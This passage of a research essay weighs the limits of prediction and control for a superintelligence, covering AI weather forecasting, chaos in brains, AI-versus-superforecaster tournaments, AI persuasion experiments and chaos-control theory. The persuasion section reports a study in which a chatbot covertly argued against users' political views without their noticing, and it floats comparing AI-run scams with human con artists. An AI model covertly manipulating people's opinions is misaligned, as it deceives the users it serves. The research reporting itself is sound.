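Forecasts of particular hazards have improved more quickly. Zhang and colleagues report that the US National Hurricane Center's average five-day error in predicting an Atlantic storm's position in 2016 was smaller than its two-day error in 1990. AI has continued the trend. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) compares DeepMind's model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted the storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. These forecasts all look ahead much less than two weeks, so they show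 that forecasts could still improve usefully within the limit, but they don't test the limit itself.

### Thirty days with hindsight

In June 2026, Vonich and Hakim published the most direct challenge to the two-week limit, *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back into the network produces a longer forecast.

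A neural network also makes it easy to calculate how a small change in the input would alter the output many steps later. Vonich and Hakim made a forecast from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. They compared the forecast with ERA5 data for the following days and adjusted the starting state to reduce the difference. They repeated this hundreds of times, lengthening the forecast in stages from two days to 14.

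They did this for 732 starting times, two on every day of 2020. The adjusted states cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, with a range of 77% to 91%. For 61 of the dates, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days of weather. Those forecasts passed the usual test of usefulness for 27.5 days and stayed detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as the typical errors in reconstructions like ERA5.

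Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find each starting state, so these were not forecasts in the usual sense. They call the result an existence proof that some starting state leads to an accurate 30-day forecast, even if nobody yet knows how to find it in time. They define the limit of predictability as the point at which no change to the starting state improves the forecast. The usual definition, which earlier researchers used, is the time at which two nearly identical states have become as different as two random ones. By that measure GraphCast is clearly chaotic, with small errors doubling about once a day.

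Chaos makes this kind of fitting easier, which weakens the existence proof. Someone who knows where a pinball ended up could search the starting positions that are too close to tell apart for one that sends a simulated ball to the same place. The search would succeed because the simulator is so sensitive to the starting position, but it would not help predict where the next ball goes. The weather test is much harder to pass by luck, since each adjusted state had to match a long sequence of global weather maps. But neighbouring places and successive hours have similar weather, so those maps contain far fewer independent facts than their size suggests.

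If the adjusted states were closer to the truth, they should help any good model. Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. The largest reduction in its error was 21%, on day 4, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Some of its forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, which explains some of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from adjustments that compensated for GraphCast's mistakes.

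### Was the start wrong, or the model?

Vonich and Hakim tried to separate the two sources of error in a second paper in November, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026). They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, again with hindsight and separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. Over ten days, the best starting states cut GraphCast's error by 79%, the best changes to the model cut it by 76%, and both together cut it by 80%.

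Tuning just 1,536 numbers, about 0.004% as many as the model contains, was enough to cut the error on day 10 by 71%. A real flaw in the model should need much the same correction on every date, but each of these corrections was fitted to a single date. The large effect of so few numbers suggests that many different adjustments can make a chaotic model reproduce past weather, and most of them need not reveal what was wrong with the forecast.

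Vonich and Hakim used Pangu-Weather to check which part was a real error in the starting state. They accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. If it improved only GraphCast's, they changed GraphCast instead. The table gives the average reduction in forecast error over ten days from the adjusted starting states alone.

| Condition for changing the starting state | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
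|---|---|---|
| GraphCast's forecast improves | 79% | 14% |
| Both models' forecasts improve | 31% | 21% |

With the referee, the new starting states helped the two models by much more similar amounts. Adding the changes to GraphCast brought its total improvement back up to 75%, so most of the original gain had probably come from correcting the model or from overfitting, which means matching accidental details of one stretch of weather. The 21% figure is a better guide to how much a more accurate starting state would help. If errors double every three days, as Lorenz estimated, a 21% smaller error extends the forecast by about one day. Even this estimate may be too high, since the method still used hindsight and both models were trained on ERA5 and may share its errors.

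In their last experiment, Vonich and Hakim allowed a different change to GraphCast for each day of the forecast, and the error fell by 87%. They took this as a warning about overfitting and wrote that it raised uncertainty about their earlier claim that the 30-day result was evidence of a longer limit. That seems right. The June result still shows that GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere closely for a month when someone adjusts it using the weather that actually occurred, but it is now only weak evidence that anyone could do so without that information.

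### The missing butterfly effect

AI weather models are also chaotic, but their smallest errors grow no faster than their larger ones, which bears on the limit of prediction. Palmer describes a 2023 experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig divided a typical starting error by 1,000. The tiny errors grew very fast at first in a physics-based model, which solves the equations of air motion, as expected from Lorenz's argument, but they did not in the AI model Pangu-Weather.

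*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to coarse-graining of the training data. ERA5 describes the atmosphere in boxes tens of kilometres wide, and most AI models learn to predict 6 to 24 hours at a time. The data therefore omit individual clouds and gusts, where errors grow fastest.

They tested the explanation on a simple system that Lorenz devised in 1996, in which 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small-scale motion. They trained 12 neural networks of the same design on different amounts of detail. The networks trained on all the variables at short intervals reproduced the fast growth of tiny errors. Those trained on only the slow variables at long intervals did not reproduce it, but they predicted the slow variables about seven times more accurately.

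Coarse-graining also helps AI models run the weather backwards. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained models to do this, and one could reconstruct the large-scale pattern 6.5 days into the past, compared with predicting it 9.1 days into the future. Running a physics-based model backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past and any error in undoing them grows very quickly, especially at the smallest scales. A model that doesn't represent those scales avoids most of this error growth.

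The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which comes as four networks that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with 1-hour steps. Tiny errors also grew much faster with 1-hour steps, almost as they do in a physics-based model. Some of the drop in forecast length may have occurred because the 1-hour network takes 24 steps to cover a day and can make a new mistake at each one. It also produced variation at very small scales, where ERA5 has hardly any. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that its fast error growth is the real butterfly effect. The simpler system is better evidence for their explanation, because they knew its equations exactly.

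In another test, in September 2026, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues examined four AI systems designed to show uncertainty by producing many possible forecasts from one starting point (*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*). They took 50 five-day forecasts from each system and measured how the winds in them drifted apart. In all four, the differences spread from small scales to larger ones, as they should, but the systems did not reproduce the fast early growth at small scales well. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, differences in three of the systems began near their maximum, leaving little room for growth. In the fourth, NeuralGCM, they began much smaller but did not grow as expected. The evidence on this early growth is thin because the test used a single starting date.

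Coarse-graining helps explain how AI models forecast so well after training on only about 40 years of data. An earlier estimate was that around 10³⁰ years of data would be needed, but it assumed that a forecaster would search past weather for a close match to the present. The AI models instead learn the average effect of small motions on large ones, without having to predict the small motions or carrying over their errors.

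But the slow growth of tiny errors inside an AI model is not evidence that the atmosphere itself is more predictable. Errors in the real atmosphere still spread from small scales to large ones, even if the model leaves out small-scale features such as clouds. The model also can't determine from the averages it has learned which way a particular cluster of storms will push the jet stream. Vonich and Hakim suggested in June that small-scale errors may affect large scales only weakly, in which case it would be correct for AI models to leave out the small scales. Experiments with GraphCast can't settle that question, because it doesn't simulate those scales.

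### What would move the limit

The case for a limit near two weeks now rests mostly on physics-based simulations in which forecasts from nearly perfect starting states stop being useful after about 15 days. Lorenz's argument gives the reason to expect little from further improvement. The exact figure is less certain. Vonich and Hakim cite other simulations, with grids fine enough to represent storms, in which errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics. "Two to three weeks" describes the evidence better, and Palmer notes that the range also varies from day to day with the state of the atmosphere.

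The clearest evidence against the limit would be real-time forecasts of daily weather, made without knowledge of later weather, that stayed useful for 20 days or more across many dates. An easier test would be to run Vonich and Hakim's adjusted starting states in a physics-based model that represents storms. They suggest trying the states in traditional models. If the forecasts were still good after three or four weeks, in a model where tiny errors grow as fast as they do in the real atmosphere, overfitting to GraphCast would be a much less likely explanation for their accuracy.

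Leaving aside any attempt to steer the weather, a superintelligence could probably achieve most of the improvement in forecasts that is still possible. It might infer the current state of the atmosphere more accurately from existing observations, or design better instruments and decide where to put them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reducing the uncertainty in the starting state tenfold would extend forecasts of large weather systems by up to five days, and forecasts of thunderstorms by much less. If Lorenz was right about the smallest scales, a further tenfold reduction would add much less than the first.

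A superintelligence would have more room to improve forecasts that don't depend on the weather of a particular day. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of their random errors, and Vonich and Hakim cite work that found such averages had skill for about 23 days. ECMWF notes that slow changes in the ocean, such as El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, are predictable for longer than individual storms. These changes shift the odds of wet or dry seasons far away. Lorenz pointed out in 1975 that a forecaster who knew how sea temperatures would change could predict the average weather that went with them, though he thought there might be too few observations at the time to show how much those averages differed.

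## How predictable are people and societies?

Meteorologists can test a limit on weather forecasts by running the atmosphere's equations from two nearly identical starting states. Nobody has equations like that for an election or a marriage, so claims about how far anyone could predict human affairs depend heavily on the weaker evidence of how well people and machines have done so far.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made such a claim in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to far outperform people, as it does in chess, on relatively few real-world mental tasks. In many other areas, they argue, chance plays such a large part that the irreducible error is high and people already perform close to the limit. Barak and Edelman make a similar argument about long-term strategy.

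Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They describe these predictions as the median outcome and say they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as impatience. If they are right, a superintelligence would have little room to surpass people in two skills that would be very useful for gaining power.

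### Chaos in the brain

*Chaos in Humans* (Heninger and Johnson, AI Impacts, 2023) reviews evidence that nerve cells can behave chaotically, a possible physical reason why people might be unpredictable. The standard equations for a nerve cell's electrical activity, which Hodgkin and Huxley derived from experiments on a squid's giant nerve fibre, can produce steady, repeating or chaotic behaviour. Experimenters have also found signs of chaos in single nerve cells from living animals, including a sea slug.

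Connecting neurons can create chaos or remove it. In one small network from a guinea pig's brain, cells that behaved like regular oscillators alone became chaotic when connected, and uncertainty about their state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In other experiments, chaotic neurons became regular once they joined a network.

The retina can switch between order and chaos as its input changes. If a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds the same way to each flash. Above nine flashes a second, it alternates between two responses. Above 12, the pattern repeats every four flashes, and above 15 the response becomes chaotic.

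The evidence for chaos in the whole brain is less clear. Each scalp electrode records from millions of neurons at once, and researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise. Recordings of epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

Heninger and Johnson conclude that some brain activity becomes inherently unpredictable within a second. They infer that even a detailed simulation of someone's brain could guide an attempt to manipulate that person for only about a second. This figure is rough. By the horizon formula, a simulation with an initial error of 1% would fail after two or three seconds if errors doubled as fast as they do in a seizure, and in under a tenth of a second if they doubled as fast as they did in the guinea pig's neurons. With an initial error of one part in a million, these times would rise to at most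 10 seconds and a fifth of a second, respectively. All of these times are too short to plan a conversation, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure.

But people predict one another without simulating neurons. A shopkeeper who cuts prices can expect more customers without knowing anything about their brains. Habits, incentives and character are coarse-grained facts about a person that can stay stable while the activity of individual neurons varies. Heninger and Johnson accept this, and call the strong claim that nobody can predict a person's behaviour "clearly false", because we can predict some of it long in advance.

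Chaos in the brain therefore rules out one exotic method of manipulation but leaves the ordinary methods available. It could still add irreducible error to predictions when a lot depends on one person's close decision. This would require microscopic disturbances to grow until they affected behaviour. Engineers prevent such growth in computers by making each bit settle at 0 or 1, but neurons have no such distinct states. Heninger and Johnson think chaos is likely to amplify atomic disturbances all the way up to behaviour in some parts of the brain in some circumstances, though they say this is hard to demonstrate.

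Heninger and Johnson say much less about societies. Traffic can flow chaotically, and some researchers report chaos in financial markets, but Heninger and Johnson doubt the market results. If someone found a reliable pattern in prices, traders would exploit it until it disappeared. This unpredictability does not come from the growth of small errors. A superintelligence that traded on its own forecasts would face it too, although it could profit from each pattern before the pattern vanished.

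### Early attempts to measure the limit

Two studies from before the current generation of AI tried to measure how predictable human affairs are. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 teams of researchers data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction.

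Salganik and colleagues published the results in 2020. The best predictions explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% of the variation in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. Because so many teams with different methods did about equally badly, better methods would probably not have helped much with the same data. But the challenge can't show how well a forecaster would do with additional data, such as a teenager's messages or conversations with their teachers.

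Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. Their best models explained less than half of the variation, even with a lot of information about the posts and the people who wrote them. They then simulated a similar network, where they could release the same post many times and see how much its success varied by chance. Near-perfect prediction was possible in some simulations, but only when they knew the system exactly and the posts were all alike. A little uncertainty about a post's quality considerably reduced the best achievable accuracy.

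This is more informative than a record of failed predictions, because rerunning events distinguishes errors caused by chance from errors caused by ignorance. But it measures the limit in a model of Twitter, and the real network might be more or less predictable than the model.

### AI against the superforecasters

Forecasting tournaments provide most of the recent evidence. Some people, known as superforecasters, consistently beat other participants at estimating the chances of political and economic events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares their accuracy with that of AI systems. Half of the questions in each round come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where many people bet on events or estimate their chances.

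In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in overall accuracy. Cassi's system, which searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In preliminary results on data questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters. The institute cautioned that the margins of error overlapped substantially, so the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

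Parity came sooner than many people expected. In an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute had extrapolated that it would come in November 2026, with a wide margin of error. In a February 2026 survey discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028. Progress therefore doesn't seem to have slowed much as AI approached the human level.

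In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but agrees that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and research has found that teams do better than individuals. This objection matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was mainly about teams.

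Good Judgment also complained that some of the market questions are really about data, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Neither requires much political judgement. Some superforecasters in the February survey also said that because so many AI systems enter every two weeks, one would eventually pass the human score by luck.

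The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of forecasts from superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should address the problem that the existing human forecasts are old. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on 19 November 2026, still cited the ForecastBench result from July.

A newer comparison gives people and machines the same questions at the same time, so it doesn't rely on the old baseline. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters at the site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. The difference was far too small to be statistically significant. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking.

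AI has done better in some open competitions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows an AI system leading the Metaculus Cup on 20 August, with two others in the top five. A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

The first of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions has held so far, because AI has matched trained people but not meaningfully outperformed them. The evidence for their explanation, that people are already close to the limit, is much weaker.

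### Can anyone beat the market?

Market prices are a demanding standard for forecasts because they combine the information of many people with money at stake. If prices were close to the limit of what anyone could know, neither AI nor superforecasters could reliably improve on them.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the prices, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for multiple tests. The comparison was a little unfair to the entries, because the price shown with each question was ten days older and less accurate. Even so, three quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than a forecaster who copied the older price.

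Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Dominus argues that their results deserve more weight because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whose lead over the market would be significant if theirs were the only test. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it ranked so high on the same leaderboard.

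In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents forecast all 104 matches of the tournament, none of which they could have seen in training. The betting market was very slightly more accurate than the best agent, and most of the agents' probabilities closely followed the market's. Football may well have a lot of irreducible error. Teams that the market gave about an 81% chance of winning won about that often, so they failed to win roughly one match in five.

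Other results suggest that market forecasts can be improved. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better predictions than the market alone. That could not happen if prices already reflected everything a forecaster could find out. The main tests used past events, so later news could have leaked into the system's searches. Alur and colleagues checked for such leaks and ran a smaller live trial, in which the system was competitive with the market.

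Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that, the day before the US midterm elections, human superforecasters' estimates for 16 Senate races were more accurate than the prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. This is weaker evidence than 16 separate wins would be, because races held on the same day tend to swing together. Most of the clearest differences came from the superforecasters giving higher chances to Democrats who went on to win, so one correct judgement about the national mood could have produced much of their lead.

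### Why a tie can't reveal a ceiling

Most of these comparisons use the Brier score, the square of the difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an event has a probability *q* given everything the forecaster could have found out, and the forecaster says *p*. The average score is then

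*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term is the irreducible error. The second comes from the forecaster's mistake and is zero when *p* equals *q*. A tournament measures only the total, because each event happens once and nobody observes *q*.

On 57 market questions from 2024, superforecasters scored 0.083. A perfect forecaster would get that score if every event had either a 9% or a 91% chance of happening, which would leave no room for improvement. But even if enough research could have settled every question in advance, a much less skilled forecaster would get the same score by giving a 71% chance to each outcome that occurred. Forecasts could then improve a great deal. If an AI system also scored 0.083, we still wouldn't know which case was closer to the truth.

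AI might also match human accuracy because it relies on human forecasts. ForecastBench gave its own test models the same questions with and without the market price. Dominus found that the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These were simple models without the search tools of the leading systems, so the leading systems may depend on prices much less. But an AI system that mostly repeats human estimates would stay close to human accuracy, whatever the limit on forecasting accuracy.

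The next few seasons of live forecasting tournaments should be more informative. If AI systems keep improving at other tasks but their forecasting scores stay level with those of the best people, the case for a nearby ceiling on forecasting accuracy will become much stronger. If AI systems clearly outperform the best people, that will show that people had not reached the ceiling.

Some forecasting errors already look reducible. Alexander writes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. A single surprise like this could be chance, but chance alone should not produce errors in the same direction year after year.

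Ordinary tournament questions also don't test well how useful forecasts are for choosing actions, which is mainly why an agent needs them. To choose a policy, an agent needs to know what would happen if it chose differently. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are about how likely one event is if another happens. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at these. Questions about cause and effect are even harder to score, because nobody sees the outcome of the policy that wasn't chosen.

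The institute is working around this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play the rest of the game many times. They could use the same replays to count how often each outcome follows from a given position. They would then know *q* and could measure how far a forecaster was from the ceiling. The result would apply directly only to the game, but nobody can currently make this measurement for real politics.

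### Persuasion

The second prediction concerns persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further AI moved it.

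| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in these groups had an estimated effect as large as the AI systems' average.

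AI's advantage came largely from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Narayanan and Kapoor had named speed as an important human limitation but thought it was irrelevant in most areas. In these conversations, it accounted for AI's whole measured lead over the coached debaters. The tie at equal speed could mean that the best people are close to the limit of what 50-word messages can achieve, but it could equally mean that current AI and the debaters are about equally far below that limit.

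Nobody had to give anything up to change their opinion, so these experiments don't test persuasion against self-interest. In a further experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. This comes closer to testing the prediction, since donors end up with less money, but many people give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier test in which participants could donate a £20 bonus to charity. The new results are strong evidence against the broader idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in text. They are little help in judging whether AI could talk people into seriously harming their own interests.

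Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether AI could change people's opinions without their noticing. They gave 3,160 participants four weeks to get used to a chatbot. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. The researchers chose this topic because they expected views on it to be relatively easy to change.

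The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about a thirtieth of the typical spread in people's views. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. Some of the difference may arise because a chatbot that has to avoid suspicion can't raise the subject often, but any agent that wanted to stay hidden would face the same constraint. The experiment therefore suggests a practical limit on covert influence, although it too measured opinions and did not test whether people would act against their own interests.

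Open persuasion also needs a willing audience. Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the large effects found in experiments have not carried over to the real world, even though every political campaign can now use the same models. One likely reason is that the experimenters paid or recruited people to talk with the models, while a campaign has to get people's attention first.

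A direct test of the second prediction would have AI and trained people compete to persuade participants to do something that would leave them much worse off, but an ethics committee would probably reject it. Fraud records might be better evidence, because human con artists already persuade people to act against their own interests. Investigators could compare how often people pay human con artists and how often they pay when an AI system runs the same kind of scam.

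## Can an agent control what it cannot predict?

According to *You can't predict a game of pinball*, nobody can predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces, yet some people are extremely good at pinball. In a comment on the post, the writer Gwern Branwen based the main reply to the chaos argument on this fact. Expert players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that score points and return it, so they rarely need to predict its path among the disks. According to Branwen, professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired.

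Branwen also asked what would have changed if the post's calculation had given 13 bounces, or 1,200, instead of 12. The post's conclusion about skill presumably did not depend on the number.

Branwen argues more broadly that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. A controller that reacts very fast can manage with poor forecasts and weak pushes. For example, the hot plasma in a fusion reactor is highly chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds if left alone, but fairly simple control systems can hold it in place because they react very fast.

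Branwen goes too far in arguing that a chaotic system must be extremely insensitive in some places because it is so sensitive in others, so a controller can concentrate on avoiding the sensitive places. This is true of a real pinball table because it has ramps. But among the three disks, every bounce magnifies the error, so the ball has no insensitive region to stay in.

*chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, another forum post, objects that if chaos is common and planning requires prediction, the chaos argument would also show that humans can't achieve much. This defeats a crude version of the argument, but Heninger and Johnson claim only that some abilities have low ceilings.

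### Keeping a rod upright

Feedback control is easiest to understand in a system with one unstable direction, such as a light, metre-long rod with a weight at the top, balanced on someone's palm. Near the upright position, any lean grows exponentially, as errors do in a chaotic system, and doubles about every 0.22 seconds. The rod itself isn't chaotic, since it stays down once it falls.

The controller measures how far the top of the rod has moved from vertical, with an error of up to a millimetre. It calculates that the lean will double before the next measurement, and it moves the palm to cancel the predicted lean. By the next measurement, the error has doubled too, so the top is at most two millimetres from vertical. The controller then measures again and repeats the correction.

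Without corrections, a lean of one millimetre would grow to a metre in 2.2 seconds. The controller keeps the rod within two millimetres of vertical for as long as it keeps working, even though it never forecasts more than 0.22 seconds ahead. Errors don't build up because each new measurement replaces the old forecast.

If the measurements arrive late, the controller has to extrapolate from old information, and its error keeps doubling during the delay. The table shows the effect for a controller that knows exactly how it has moved the palm, in a room with no draughts.

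| Delay before a measurement arrives | Largest lean at the top of the rod |
|---|---|
| None | 2 mm |
| 0.22 seconds | 4 mm |
| 1.1 seconds | 6.4 cm |
| 2.2 seconds | 2 m (the rod has fallen) |

An agent that can choose between Branwen's substitutes, reacting sooner and measuring better, will therefore usually gain more from reacting sooner. To make up for a delay of 1.1 seconds, the controller needs measurements 32 times more precise, and for a delay of 2.2 seconds it needs them about 1,000 times more precise.

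A controller can also fail because it is too weak. If it can shift the rod by at most five centimetres between measurements, any lean of more than five centimetres will keep growing, however well the controller predicts it.

### Small nudges at the right moment

Unlike the rod, a chaotic system keeps returning close to states it has been in before, which makes it easier to control. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke used this in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) to design a way of controlling chaos with very little force, now usually called the OGY method.

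A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits. A system exactly on one of these orbits would repeat the same motion forever, but the slightest disturbance drives it away. As the system moves around its attractor, it eventually passes close to each orbit.

The controller first records the system's behaviour and looks for short stretches that almost repeat. It needs no equations, and measuring one quantity is often enough. It then chooses the periodic orbit with the best performance and observes the system once per cycle, so that the orbit appears as a single point. In the simplest case, deviations from that point shrink in one direction and grow by a factor λ each cycle in another.

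The controller then waits until the system comes near the point by itself. When it does, the controller slightly changes one adjustable setting, such as a voltage. This moves the point for one cycle, and the controller chooses the change so that the system lands on the line along which deviations shrink. Let *e* be the deviation in the growing direction, and let *g* be how far a unit change in the setting moves the point in that direction. The required change is

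δ*p* = (λ/(λ − 1)) × (*e*/*g*)

The setting can then return to normal while the system approaches the orbit on its own. The nudge is small because *e* is small, and further small nudges correct any remaining errors.

Ott and colleagues tested the method on the Hénon map, a standard chaotic system with two variables, and found that the average wait before control took hold grew as they lowered the limit on the size of the nudges. By their formula, a limit one-tenth as large makes the average wait about 15 times longer. Noise has little effect if it never exceeds a certain size, but occasional larger shocks knock the system off the orbit, and it then wanders chaotically until it comes close again.

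A controller can use a chaotic system's sensitivity to small changes to steer it to a target sooner. Lecture slides by Bradley (2015) describe a simulation of the Lorenz equations in which switching one setting four times brought the system to its target 240 times faster.

Within a year, experimenters had used the method to hold a physical system on each of two orbits and switch between them at will. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists successes with a magnetic ribbon, an electronic circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and a chemical reaction.

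Some systems cycle too quickly for the controller to measure them and respond in time. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) dealt with this by calculating each nudge one or more cycles in advance. Prediction made up for the controller's lack of speed, as Branwen's argument suggests it can. As with the rod, though, each extra cycle of delay multiplies the prediction error.

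Ott and colleagues pointed out that chaos can be an advantage. Small nudges only slightly change a system with one stable rhythm, but they can steer a chaotic system into many different orbits. They speculated that the brains of higher animals might depend on this flexibility. AI Impacts describes a possible example in rabbits. The nerve cells that process smells fire chaotically until the rabbit encounters a smell it has learned, then settle into a repeating pattern specific to that smell. Each pattern seems to follow one of the unstable orbits in the original chaos.

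However, OGY can only hold a system on an orbit that the system already has. An agent that wants some other behaviour must push harder or change the system itself. The successful experiments also involved systems whose important motion had only a few unstable directions, far fewer than in an economy or the atmosphere.

### Shaking, timing and spaceflight

Some unstable systems can be controlled without observing them. If the pivot of a pendulum vibrates up and down fast enough, the pendulum will stay balanced upside down. The vibration makes upright a stable position, so small errors die out without any correction. For a light rod ten centimetres long and a pivot that moves one centimetre each way, by the standard theory, the minimum is a little over 22 vibrations a second. Branwen calls this method the stupidest possible controller, and *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* notes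 that it also works on a double pendulum, which is chaotic when it swings freely.

The lecture notes *Controlling Chaos*, which share their title with the 1990 paper, describe an experiment on heart muscle that was beating chaotically. Stimulating the muscle at regular intervals did not make it beat regularly, but stimulating it at moments chosen by an analysis like OGY's did. Each stimulus was strong enough to force a beat, however, so it was not really a small nudge.

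Spacecraft designers use unstable orbits to save fuel. One of the unstable periodic orbits that Bradley describes is the halo orbit, which circles a point where the pull of two large bodies balances the craft's motion. Designers used the theory of such orbits to plan the path of NASA's Genesis probe, which collected particles from the Sun and returned them to Earth in 2004. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth--Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) applies chaos control to keeping a spacecraft near a point that forms an equilateral triangle with the Earth and the Moon. Spaceflight suits these methods well because the equations are accurate, disturbances are small and errors grow slowly enough for ground controllers to correct them.

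### How much information control requires

Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, asked for the lowest rate at which a controller can receive information and still stabilise a given system. For linear systems, where each deviation grows or shrinks by a constant factor, the data-rate theorem gives the answer. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, state that a controller observing such a system at regular intervals must receive more bits per interval than the sum of log₂|η| over all the unstable directions, where η is the factor by which a deviation in that direction grows in one interval.

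Near an unstable orbit, a chaotic system behaves almost linearly, so the same rule applies. In continuous time, the required rate *R* in bits per second is

*R* > (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)/ln 2

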